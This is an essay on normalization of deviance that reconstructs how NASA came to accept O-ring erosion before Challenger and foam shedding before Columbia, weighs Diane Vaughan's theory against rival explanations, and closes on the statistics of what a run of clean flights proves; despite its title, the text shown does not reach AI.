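# Normalization of deviance in organizations, AI development and AI agents

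## How NASA came to fly with damaged O-rings and falling foam

Normalization of deviance is the process by which repeated departures from a standard become normal within a group. A departure is any act or result outside the current standard, whether or not anyone approved it. Once someone with authority accepts a departure, it becomes an exception. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan named the process in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Writers have since applied the term to other industries and, more recently, to artificial intelligence.

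NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Both accidents are unusually well documented because official investigators obtained the memos, review slides and problem reports. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission on the Challenger accident, reported in June 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) reconstructed the second accident and compared it with the first.

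### The joint and the rules around it

A shuttle took off with two solid rocket boosters attached to its external fuel tank. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the booster motors in Utah, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. Each motor was a stack of steel cases. Crews assembled some of the joints between cases at the launch site, and engineers called these field joints. Another joint connected the stack to the nozzle.

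At a field joint, a tongue on one case (the tang) slid into a groove on the next (the clevis), with two rubber O-rings squeezed between the metal faces. At ignition, hot gas was supposed to push against a layer of putty, which would compress the air behind it, and the air would drive the first ring (the primary) into the gap and seal it. If the primary failed, the secondary ring, a little further along, would seal the gap instead. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings, let alone burn them, so the standard allowed no O-ring damage.

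NASA ranked shuttle components by the consequences of failure and recorded the rankings in the Critical Items List. A Criticality 1 component could destroy the vehicle or kill the crew if it failed. A Criticality 1R component could do the same, but only if its backup failed too (the R stands for redundant). Program rules required most systems to survive a single failure, so a Criticality 1 component needed a waiver, which was signed permission to fly without meeting the requirement.

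Before every launch, NASA held a Flight Readiness Review, in which the evidence passed up through four levels. Contractors certified their hardware in writing at Level IV. Project managers at centers such as Marshall then reviewed it at Level III, and the program manager in Houston reviewed it at Level II. The head of space flight from NASA headquarters chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. Marshall also kept a list of open problems, and the serious ones became launch constraints. Under a 1980 Marshall rule, a constraint stayed in place until someone resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight.

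### From the first test to the first waiver

In 1977, before any shuttle had flown, Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The main purpose was to see whether the steel would hold, and it did. But the tang and clevis of the joint bent away from each other, when Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would close up. Thiokol's supervisor of structures recalled that the gap at the primary O-ring opened by as much as 0.052 inches. This effect, which engineers named joint rotation, would relax the squeeze on the rings in the first milliseconds after ignition, when they had to seal. Thiokol doubted that this would cause significant problems and scheduled no further tests to find out.

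Marshall's engineers disagreed. Leon Ray wrote in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable and recommended a new tang. He then drafted two memos, which his branch chief John Q. Miller signed and sent to his superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second reported that joint rotation could pull the secondary ring completely off its sealing surface and called Thiokol's position on the design "completely unacceptable". The Rogers Commission found no reply to either. Thiokol later fitted larger O-rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

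In November 1980 NASA listed the joint as Criticality 1R, where the R meant that the joint had a backup seal. But according to the entry itself, nobody could verify that the backup worked once the motor passed roughly 40 percent of its maximum expected pressure, because joint rotation had loosened the secondary ring by then. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager at the time of the accident, told the Commission that he would call that wording Criticality 1.

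O-ring damage first occurred on the second shuttle flight, STS-2, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded the primary O-ring of a field joint on the right booster to a depth of 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the Level I review for the next flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

That first measurement was the deepest erosion ever found on a primary ring in a field joint of a recovered booster. So in the field joints, the type of joint that failed and destroyed Challenger, the damage did not get a little deeper each time until a ring gave way. Damage did become more frequent after 1983, and it took new forms, but the clearest change was that Thiokol and Marshall accepted a wider range of it.

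After new tests in 1982, Marshall's management finally accepted that the secondary ring stopped working as a backup once the joint rotated. On December 17, 1982, Marshall changed the field joint to Criticality 1 and listed the effect of a failure as loss of mission, vehicle and crew. Michael Weeks at headquarters signed the necessary waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two officials said the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and recalled that people in the program considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

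The change of category changed few minds. Glynn Lunney, who then managed the program, testified that he had still expected two working seals except when the dimensions of the parts added up badly. Several Marshall managers believed the same. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver includes that caveat.

### Erosion acquires a limit

In February 1984 flight 41-B came back with erosion in one field joint and one nozzle joint. This time Thiokol filed a problem report, and the engineers attributed the erosion to narrow jets of hot gas that passed through holes in the putty and burned the ring where they struck. Thiokol calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test at 3,000 pounds per square inch, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still held. Marshall concluded in its problem report that the erosion was not a constraint on future launches, and at the end of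 March the Level I review approved the next flight while accepting that some erosion might occur.

The standard had changed from zero to 0.090. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later described the first decision to accept the anomaly as a turning point, because it set a precedent for tolerating it instead of eliminating it.

How much room did the new limit leave? Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, told the Commission that it was a factor of about two and a half. He was comparing the 0.053 inches of STS-2 with a test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches missing. Alton Keel, the Commission's executive director, replied that the flight reviews had set 0.090 against 0.095, which is a margin of about 5 percent. (The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to deriving any safety factor from erosion that the design did not allow.)

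NASA's leak tests were probably making the erosion worse. After assembling a joint, crews pumped air between the two rings, and the air could blow holes through the putty. When crews tested field joints at 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, there was one field-joint anomaly in nine flights. After they raised the pressure to 200 pounds in January 1984, more than half of the missions had one. Nozzle-joint anomalies rose too, from 12 percent of flights at 50 pounds to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200.

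The Rogers Commission treated the pressure as a likely but unproven cause, since NASA had also changed the putty, reused more casings and stopped inspecting O-rings on site. But Mulloy and Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer, both testified that they knew about the connection. They kept the pressure high because at lower pressure the putty could hide a ring that was not sealing at all.

### Cold weather and a failed primary ring

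Flight 51-C launched on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the coldest so far. In two field joints, hot gas got past the primary ring, and in one of them it heated the secondary ring, which had never happened before. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly found the grease between the rings "blackened just like coal". He considered this a different and worse kind of damage. A jet of gas that strikes a sealed ring removes some rubber and stops, but gas streaming past a ring that is still closing the gap erodes it much faster.

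In its analysis for the next flight, Thiokol named cold as a factor for the first time. It warned that the flight could behave the same way, and concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". As the finding moved up the levels of review, an 18-page briefing at Marshall became a single chart at the Level I review of February 21, 1985. The chart left out cold and listed the risk as acceptable because of limited exposure and redundancy, although NASA had officially ruled out relying on that redundancy more than two years earlier.

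Thiokol also ran bench tests that spring to measure how quickly an O-ring regains its shape when the metal moves away from it. At 100 degrees the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75 degrees it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50 degrees it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

The worst damage to any O-ring occurred on a warm flight and in a different joint. Flight 51-B flew in late April 1985, and in June Thiokol opened the nozzle joint of its left booster. The primary ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches. The secondary ring had held but had eroded by 0.032 inches. In February, a review at Marshall had put the maximum expected erosion in nozzle joints at 0.070 inches for the primary ring and 0.004 inches for the secondary. The actual erosion was more than twice that maximum for the primary and eight times for the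 secondary.

Mulloy responded by placing a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, starting with the flight in late July, but he waived it for that flight and each of the next five. By his account, a constraint required him to present the latest observations at each review and show that they stayed within past experience, a much weaker requirement than the one in Marshall's written definition.

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a launch constraint on the field joint as well. The nozzle result had invalidated the erosion analysis for one joint, and she thought it should have cast doubt on the analysis for the other. Mulloy answered that erosion of a secondary ring was new, whereas they had been seeing erosion of primary rings all along. He added that the leak check on that nozzle, at only 100 pounds, had probably missed a defective seal, and that the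 field joints already got the stronger check. This explanation was technically coherent, but it treated the failure as a one-off that a change in procedure could fix, so the accepted limit for the field joints stayed in place. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, but the Commission found that neither Level II nor Level I had heard of this one.

Some of the engineers were by now alarmed. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, that a repeat of the nozzle failure in a field joint could kill a crew. On August 19 Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters on every known case of O-ring damage. In their charts they called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" but also declared it safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing alone should have halted flights until the joint was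 fixed. Thiokol instead set up a task force, and in October Thiokol manager Robert Ebeling opened a progress report on it with the word "HELP!"

### How the problem left the books

In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems open for six months or more. Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problems, including the one that carried the launch constraint, although work on a solution was still under way. When Rogers asked him why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell said it was "because I was asked to do it."

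On January 23, 1986, five days before the accident, an entry in Marshall's tracking system marked the problem as closed. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error and that he had meant to reject the request to close it. The constraint did not come up in the readiness review for Challenger, so the shuttle flew with no waiver on record. No one had entered the erosion from the January 12 flight in the tracking system.

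The two official inquiries differ on how NASA classified the joint. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that NASA raised it to Criticality 1, later demoted it to 1R and then closed it out. The Rogers Commission's earlier and more detailed account does not support the demotion. According to the Commission, the field joint was 1R from November 1980 and Criticality 1 from December 1982, and no formal decision ever reversed that. But Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R on their problem reports, and Marshall's tracking system still listed the field joint as 1R on March 7, 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. The nozzle joint was in fact 1R, which may have added to the confusion.

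The documents show that one set of papers listed the stricter category while the workforce carried on as if the old one still applied. A demotion would have meant that officials looked at the stricter category and decided to relax it.

### The night before launch

On January 27, 1986, forecasters predicted a temperature of about 26 degrees Fahrenheit for the Challenger launch the next morning. Thiokol's engineers in Utah asked for a discussion, and at 8:45 that evening they began a conference call with Marshall's managers, some in Alabama and some at the launch site in Florida. The Rogers Commission took testimony from most of the main participants.

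Boisjoly argued that cold rubber would be slower to seal, and that the secondary ring might then be unable to stop the leak. When asked to quantify this, he said he could not. Someone on the line pointed out that a flight at 75 degrees had also shown soot behind a primary ring, so temperature did not obviously separate good flights from bad ones. Boisjoly answered that the soot on the cold flight had been far blacker and more extensive. Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53 degrees.

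The 53-degree figure was the temperature of 51-C, the flight whose damage had frightened Boisjoly a year before, and not a design limit. By then, even the engineers who wanted to stop the launch were treating the coldest previous launch as the limit, which made their position hard to defend when others asked what was special about 53.

Mulloy thought the primary ring would still seal, and he objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He said that under the new rule they might not be able to launch until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster program, asked for five minutes off the line.

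The break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson went through their objections again with sketches and photographs, and stopped when they saw they were not persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior Thiokol executive in the room, then said it was time for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, relying on the test in which a ring had sealed with 0.125 inches cut away and on the secondary ring being in position if the primary failed. At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launch.

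Lund later explained his change of mind to the Commission. He said that in every earlier review Thiokol had had to show that the motor was ready to fly, but that evening he and his colleagues found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and they could not. He did not notice the switch until some days later. Accounts differ on how hard Marshall pushed. Mulloy stressed that Thiokol itself had asked for the break, and Mason said that Marshall's comments made little difference to him. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed itself at Marshall's urging, and against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

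At about 11:30 p.m., some fifteen minutes after the conference ended, Mulloy spoke by telephone with Aldrich, the program manager at Level II. Mulloy said that rough seas might keep the recovery ships from retrieving booster parts. He did not mention the O-rings, because he regarded them as a Level III matter that had been settled at that level. Aldrich, the head of space flight and the launch director did not know that Thiokol had objected.

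The data for a better argument already existed. The managers had compared temperatures only among flights with O-ring damage, and those flights show no pattern. The Rogers Commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had shown distress on three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above and on all four flights at 63 degrees or below. These counts hold only for the field joints, since nozzle O-rings were damaged on many warm flights, and the 20 include one flight whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. Four cold flights are also a small sample. Even so, the comparison would have given Boisjoly something like the numbers he lacked. Challenger launched with an estimated joint temperature of 31 degrees, and a field joint in its right booster failed.

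### Foam

The shuttle's external tank held liquid hydrogen and oxygen, so the manufacturer covered it with insulating foam. The orbiter, the winged part that carried the crew, flew beside the tank and was covered in heat-resistant tiles that a thumbnail could mark. So NASA's original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from normal wear due to heating. After the first flight, in 1981, NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles damaged by debris. Engineers said afterward that they would have struggled to clear the vehicle for flight if they had known this would happen.

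As with the O-rings, flights continued and the orbiters came home. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board paid particular attention to the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam shaped by hand near one of the struts between the tank and the orbiter. The first known foam loss there was in June 1983, when a 19-by-12-inch piece came off. NASA logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly, which required the agency to resolve the problem before the next launch or prove it harmless. Managers closed the anomaly once workers had repaired the tiles. The paperwork for the next flight contains nothing about why the foam had come off.

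After a larger loss of foam in 1992, one NASA office closed the event as an accepted risk, meaning a known threat that the program would tolerate, while another closed it as not a safety issue. In 1993 managers began to close foam events as "in-family", a term for problems that the program had already experienced and analyzed and believed it understood. NASA had introduced the term after Challenger so that unfamiliar problems would get more attention, which meant that familiar ones got less.

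There were warnings that debris could seriously damage a shuttle. In 1988 debris from a booster nose cap knocked a tile off Atlantis. The commander later told the Board that the heat of re-entry might have burned through if a thick aluminum plate had not happened to lie underneath. In 1997 foam from another part of the tank left 308 marks on Columbia. NASA tested remedies over nine flights, then closed the anomaly when the shedding had fallen back to what the Board describes as its usual level.

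On October 7, 2002, flight STS-112 lost a chunk of the bipod ramp measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches, which gouged a ring at the base of a booster. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the loss as an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done with every earlier bipod loss it had noticed. The program's managers refused for the first time. They assigned an "action" instead, a lower status that let flights continue, and asked the tank project to report on the cause by December 5, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. The deadline then slipped past the planned return of the following flight, STS-107, so two crews would fly before the analysis was due. Schedule pressure seems to have contributed, since a long delay would have kept a space station crew in orbit past its limit and postponed a major milestone in building the station.

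On October 31, the tank project argued for flying largely by listing past successes. It said that in 112 missions foam had never caused damage that threatened a flight, that the people who applied it had over 20 years' experience, and that a new loss was no more likely than before. It also claimed that the ramp's design had not changed, which was false. NASA's safety office put the chance of no foam loss from that area at 99 percent. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one in ten. Two of the seven had gone unnoticed until the Board asked NASA to review its old images.

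Columbia launched as STS-107 on January 16, 2003. Foam from the left bipod ramp hit its wing 81.9 seconds into the flight. Managers classified the strike as a maintenance issue and decided against photographing the wing in orbit. On February 1, the orbiter broke up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven.

Booster engineers had documented their growing alarm about the O-rings, but the Board found no similar record of alarm about foam. It also disagreed with the Rogers Commission about how such decisions look to the people making them. The Commission had concluded that NASA accepted growing risk apparently because it "got away with it last time", and had quoted Feynman's comparison with Russian roulette. The Board replied that a roulette player knows the gun may be loaded. NASA's managers and engineers considered one launch at a time, usually with a clean flight or two between those with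 problems, and each decision had seemed correct to them.

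## What normalization of deviance means

The Columbia board concluded that each decision to fly had seemed correct to the people making it. Diane Vaughan had reached the same conclusion about Challenger. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review of her research by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, notes that Vaughan first testified to the board as an expert and then helped develop its chapters on organizational causes. The board therefore applied her theory to a second accident but did not independently confirm it.

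Vaughan started with the opposite theory, that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule, because she had written about corporate crime and the early news about Challenger suggested it. She told Davies (1996), in *Risk in the rules*, that she spent a year on the hearing transcripts and then several more on documents NASA had produced before the accident, because she expected hindsight to distort what people told her afterward. She studied the three most controversial alleged violations closely and concluded that the managers had followed NASA's rules in all three. Commission members had, for example, thought a waiver meant that a manager had brushed a requirement aside, but at NASA it was a formal procedure.

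Vaughan therefore needed another explanation, which she called "normalization of deviance." Her most exact definition is in *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (Vaughan, 1997), an article for people who fight wildfires. When the boosters' design did not perform as predicted, the engineers and managers responsible for them would first treat the evidence as a sign of danger. After considering it, they would reinterpret it as acceptable in their official decisions. She told Davies, more loosely, that behavior outsiders see as deviant can become normal to the people inside an organization.

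Vaughan's term covers two meanings, and the difference between them has caused a lot of confusion. Engineers use "deviation" to mean a result outside the predicted range, while sociologists use "deviance" to mean conduct that violates a group's norms.

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published in 1996 and enlarged in 2015, follows the booster joint through a cycle of five steps:

1. A signal of potential danger appears.
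2. An official act acknowledges the danger.
3. Engineers review the evidence.
4. A second official act accepts the risk.
5. The shuttle launches.

The O-ring erosion of February 1984 went through all five steps, from the damaged rings and Thiokol's problem report to the Level I review and the next flight. The engineers judged later damage against the damage they had already accepted.

Steps two and four produce documents, so an investigator can date the acceptance without guessing what anyone privately believed. People can also officially accept a deviation while privately worrying about it. Vaughan points out that the booster engineers grew more concerned during 1985 but still recommended launch at each formal review.

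### Three layers of explanation

Vaughan's *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) explains why capable people repeated this cycle for years. Its explanation has three layers, which are the work group's own decisions, a "culture of production" around the group, and structural secrecy.

The work group consisted of the managers and engineers at Marshall and Thiokol who dealt with the boosters every day. The machine they worked on had no precedent and needed repairs after every flight, so finding damage was a normal part of the job. In 1981 NASA issued a document, "The Acceptable Risk Process", which acknowledged that some risk would remain after everyone had done all they could. Within a few years the group shared the belief that the joint was an acceptable risk, and it interpreted new damage in light of that belief.

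The way the evidence arrived made this easier. Vaughan calls some of the signals mixed, meaning that a sign of danger was followed by signs that all was well. A ring would come back eroded, and the engineers would trace the damage to a local cause, such as a piece of lint on the ring, and fix it. The rings from the next few flights would then come back undamaged.

Weak signals were hard to interpret, or seemed to come from circumstances too unusual to recur. Her example is the January 1985 shuttle launch, which followed three nights of 19 or 20 degrees Fahrenheit on the pad. Nobody expected Florida to be that cold again, and Roger Boisjoly said there was "no scramble to get temperature data".

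Routine signals appeared so often that people took them as proof the machine was working as expected. Vaughan writes that by mid-1985 erosion was occurring on every flight. The group knew its leak check made erosion more likely and had decided that a properly seated ring was worth some erosion. More erosion therefore seemed to confirm that the engineers understood the joint.

Vaughan is a little generous to the group about the cold. She writes that the group had no evidence at the time that temperature had caused the January damage. But Thiokol named cold as a factor within weeks, and its bench tests that spring supported this. Those tests were evidence, although the group was used to arguing from flights rather than laboratory results.

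The culture of production was a set of demands from outside the group. NASA had inherited a rule from the Apollo program of the 1960s that engineers must support their recommendations with rigorous numbers. Congress added demands about cost and schedule, because NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising that it would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites. More contractors and new federal requirements then added a great deal of procedure and paperwork.

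Together these demands made it much easier to continue than to stop. The group had calculations showing that the joint would hold. NASA would have had to halt flights for long tests to find out why the joint was behaving as it did, and an engineer's hunch was not enough to justify that. Following every procedure also reassured people. According to Vaughan, they understood that the boosters worked but not why they worked as they did.

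In this account, people can hurry without being ordered to. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers set their own deadline because NASA would start fueling the external tank at about half past midnight, and emptying it would be slow and expensive. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them as a set. The person writing the final recommendation had not seen all of the data, and Marshall's managers soon found inconsistencies.

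Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for the way division of labor and hierarchy hide the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight, even when nobody is concealing anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers relied on each work group for information and could challenge only what it presented. In *System Effects*, a chapter written after the Columbia accident, Vaughan adds that NASA's internal safety staff depended on NASA for money and authority, although they were supposed to check its work, and could not run their own tests.

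The same problem occurred on a small scale during the conference call. While Thiokol's line was muted, the people in Alabama and Florida thought the launch was about to be canceled, and Marshall's top decision-maker was making a list of people to call. The engineers in Utah didn't know this. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launch, someone asked whether anybody had more to say, and the engineers who still objected said nothing.

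Vaughan holds that the accident required all three layers together. That claim seems hard to test with two accidents at one agency, since all three layers were present both times.

### Did the managers know?

A simpler rival explanation is that managers break a rule whenever the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, allowing for the chance of avoiding or delaying punishment. Vaughan calls such a manager an "amoral calculator". In this account of the Challenger launch, NASA needed flights to earn money, and its managers heard a clear warning, launched anyway and kept the warning from their superiors.

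Two Thiokol engineers gave testimony that seems to support this. Boisjoly told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he felt management was under a lot of pressure to launch and had made a very tough decision, which he disagreed with. He was harsher later in *Ethical Decisions*, where he calls the private discussion in which Thiokol's managers reversed themselves an unethical forum for making the decision. A teaching case from the Online Ethics Center gives as a motive the managers' fear that NASA would bring in a second booster supplier if they delayed the flight.

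Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that before the break nobody at Thiokol had recommended launch, and that he could not recall anyone at NASA disputing that cold made matters worse. During the break he argued with Lawrence Mulloy about a specification that qualified the motor for 40 to 90 degrees. Mulloy said the range meant the average temperature of the propellant, which forecasters put at 55 degrees, so other parts could safely be colder. McDonald called this "absolutely ridiculous" because the motor held so much propellant that even a long spell below zero would hardly change its average temperature.

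Someone who already suspects Mulloy would read this as a manager bending a rule to get the answer he wants. It fits Vaughan's account about as well, since Mulloy may have sincerely thought that anything within the specification was safe.

Vaughan's reply rests on several facts about the people involved:

- The engineers who objected that night had themselves recommended the earlier flights, despite the damage.
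- Some engineers favored launching, but the Commission called only opponents to testify.
- According to a popular rumor, NASA wanted the crew in orbit for a live link with President Reagan during his State of the Union address. But NASA never allowed outside communication with a crew in its first 48 hours in orbit.
- Managers who believed that a morning launch was unsafe could have waited for the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50 degrees.
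- All but one of the Thiokol engineers left the conference expecting more damage to the joint, but no catastrophe.

Boisjoly's testimony supports the first of these. He had copied his main chart word for word from the briefing to NASA headquarters the previous August, and he said it set out why they were continuing to fly. He called one test result on it "my comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". So Thiokol showed Marshall's managers a chart it had previously used to justify flying, this time to persuade them to stop.

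The point about the afternoon is weaker, because waiting until then would have had a drawback. McDonald testified that he had suggested waiting and was told that NASA had already considered it and decided against it because of visibility or weather at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

Another part of McDonald's testimony supports Vaughan's account. During the call he had said that cold would harm both O-rings, but the primary far more than the secondary, because the leak check pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove and the secondary to the right side. He meant this as a reason for caution, but some listeners thought he was arguing for launch, because he had said that the secondary was in position. He also admitted to the Commission that he had never said he was opposed to launching.

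Vaughan goes too far when she writes that nobody violated any rule in deciding about the boosters. Marshall breached NASA's requirements by failing to report the O-ring launch constraint to Level II. Official papers are also unlikely to reveal cynical motives, because a manager who knowingly gambled on safety would have filled in the same forms.

On the main question, though, I think the evidence favors Vaughan, at least against the crude version of the amoral calculator theory. A manager who expected the joint to fail had no reason to launch, since losing a shuttle would delay the schedule far more than postponing the launch. A milder version is still plausible, in which managers may have sensed that the risk had risen by some unknown amount and let the schedule influence how much proof they demanded before they would stop. Vaughan says that production pressure had a tremendous impact on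 everyone involved. People still disagree about how aware managers were of making that trade, and the testimony and documents can't settle it.

### Accepted anomalies and skipped procedures

Most people today use the term differently. Patient Safety Learning's *Diane Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance* describes people who grow so used to deviant behavior that they no longer consider it deviant, even though it breaks their own basic safety rules. Even Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, from the university where Vaughan now works, gives departures from safety protocols as the example.

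Nurses on a hospital ward might silence an alarm without checking the patient because the alarm is usually false. One nurse does it, the others see it, and after a few months nobody remarks on it. The nurses never ask for permission, whereas NASA's engineers wrote up the damage, analyzed it and sought approval to fly, believing the rules required this.

Vaughan cautiously extends her idea to broken rules, writing that the process may play a role in misconduct elsewhere, but she admits that the research is limited. She cites, among other studies, one by the criminologist Peter Grabosky, who examined 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies and found careful weighing of pros and cons in only two.

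Another is a study of price-fixing among makers of heavy electrical equipment. The executives knew it was illegal but considered it normal because the whole industry did it. She also discusses the Ford Pinto. Ford's officials compared the cost of fixing a dangerous design with the cost of the expected deaths, at $200,000 a life, and went ahead with production. Someone who had studied the case suggested to her that the officials may simply have seen this as good business.

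These last two examples make the distinction she draws at NASA less clear. The price-fixers knew they were breaking the law. Ford's officials did calculate, and if anything had become normal there, it was the calculating. So finding that a group has normalized something does not show that its members were innocent or unaware of the danger.

Some of Vaughan's account carries over to the ward. In both settings, repeating a deviation without visible harm can change what a group considers normal. Newcomers may object at first, then join in after being told that this is how things are done. An outsider may immediately notice deviations that the group no longer sees.

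Her claim that people felt safe because they were following the rules does not apply to the nurses, who are not following them. Structural secrecy also works differently. NASA's senior reviewers knew about the erosion and accepted the group's assessment of it, whereas a hospital's managers may never hear about the alarms. Stricter enforcement might well help on the ward, but at NASA people were already following the rules and felt reassured by doing so.

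Vaughan also argues that the threat of punishment has little effect on people who do not think they are doing anything wrong. That applies to a nurse who has forgotten that the check matters, but much less to one who skips it except when an inspector is watching.

### Migration, practical drift and drift into failure

Three other accounts of gradual decline are often equated with normalization of deviance. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that workers can vary how they do things within limits set by cost, workload and safety. Management pushes them to cut costs, and they look for ways to save effort. Both pressures tend to move the work toward the boundary of safe operation, and workers may find that boundary only by crossing it.

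In Rasmussen's model, no one has to break a standard or accept a departure from one. A trucking company could cut its rest breaks to the legal minimum and move much closer to an accident without breaking any standard. A group can also normalize a departure that is nowhere near dangerous.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, introduced "practical drift" in a 2000 book to explain why two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994, killing 26 people. Practical drift is the slow separation of local practice from written procedure. Each unit had adapted the rules to suit its daily work, which did little harm while the units operated apart. When they had to work closely together, each assumed the others were still following the written rules.

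Practical drift is closer to the hospital ward case than to NASA, because nobody reviewed and approved the changes. Vaughan cites Snook's book as evidence that such gradual slides are common in man-made disasters. But practical drift depends on a mismatch between units, whereas one small group can normalize deviance by itself.

Sidney Dekker's "drift into failure", the subject of his 2011 book, is the broadest of the three. It describes how a whole system, including its regulators, moves toward an accident through small steps that each seem reasonable. One of his cases is an Alaska Airlines jet that crashed in 2000, killing all 88 people aboard. With the regulator's approval, the airline had gradually lengthened the time between greasings of a mechanism that controlled the tail. Drift into failure can include normalization of deviance, but it also covers changes that complied with every standard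 in force.

### Three hard cases

Normalization of deviance can be harmless. Suppose a rule requires a signature from an office that closed years ago, and everyone ignores it. This meets the definition because the rule is still in force, people repeatedly depart from it, and the group considers that normal. The term should therefore describe a process and leave open whether the result is dangerous.

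Vaughan lists several reasons why people break rules, including that a rule seems irrelevant to the task or conflicts with what they believe is safe. But the people who are sure a rule is obsolete are often the ones who have grown used to ignoring it. If the organization repeals the rule, someone has to find out why it existed, and working without it is then no longer a deviation.

A single deliberate violation, however serious, is not normalization of deviance. A manager who knowingly falsifies one test result without anyone else finding out has committed misconduct. Normalization could begin if colleagues learn of it, see that nothing bad happened and start doing the same. Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one, but nobody can tell from the first act alone whether others will follow.

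A standard relaxed after new tests is the hardest of the three cases, because changing a bad standard is normal engineering. Early limits are often guesses, and organizations need to be able to correct them. A justified revision can go through all five steps of Vaughan's cycle, in which someone notices an unexpected result, acknowledges it, studies it, accepts it and carries on.

The outcome also does not show whether a limit was changed carefully or carelessly, since either kind of change can turn out well or badly by luck. It is more useful to ask whether the new evidence addresses the concern behind the old limit, and whether people would withdraw the new limit if the predictions used to justify it failed.

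The O-ring limit of February 1984 shows how closely normalization of deviance can resemble a justified revision. Thiokol had supported the limit with a physical explanation, a calculation and a laboratory test, so an outside engineer might have considered it justified despite the thin margin.

However, the analysis assumed that the ring had already sealed. The badly eroded nozzle ring of 1985 had never sealed. Marshall still kept the accepted limit for the field joints, which suggests it had normalized the deviance by then, if not before.

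## What a run of harmless exceptions proves

Thiokol and Marshall could defend the accepted limit for the field joints by pointing out that every shuttle had come home. Officials often argued this way in NASA's flight reviews, according to Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's report. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. NASA has flown n times with this departure from the standard.
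2. None of those flights ended in a loss.
3. Therefore it is safe to fly with the departure.

The argument has some force. If eroded O-rings destroyed half of the shuttles that flew with them, NASA would have found out within a few flights, so each clean flight makes a very high loss rate less believable. But the conclusion follows only if there have been enough flights to reveal the risk and the next flight resembles the earlier ones. What counts as harm also matters, since a flight can end safely and still bring back evidence of danger.

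### Twenty-four clean flights

Challenger was lost on the space shuttle program's 25th flight, after 24 flights without a loss. Suppose each flight has the same chance p of ending in a loss, and no flight affects another. The chance of n flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − p)^n. If p were 1 percent, the chance of matching NASA's record of 24 would be 0.99^24, or about 79 percent.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the risk. If p were about 12 percent, a run of 24 clean flights would happen only 5 percent of the time. Statisticians call that 12 percent figure the 95 percent upper confidence bound, and dividing 3 by the number of clean flights approximates it. At any higher rate, more than 95 percent of such runs would include at least one loss. This does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below 12 percent, because that chance would also depend on what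 else one knew about the shuttle.

So the record ruled out a very high failure rate but couldn't show that the shuttle was safe. NASA would have needed 299 clean flights to bring the upper bound on that rate down to 1 percent.

This matters because people at NASA disagreed about the risk. Feynman found estimates ranging from roughly 1 in 100, by working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, by management. At management's figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted failures among earlier rockets and found 121 in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, because the total included early flights that had exposed design errors. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk per flight.

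| Chance of loss per flight | Origin of the figure | Chance of 24 clean flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | NASA management | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | Working engineers | 79% |
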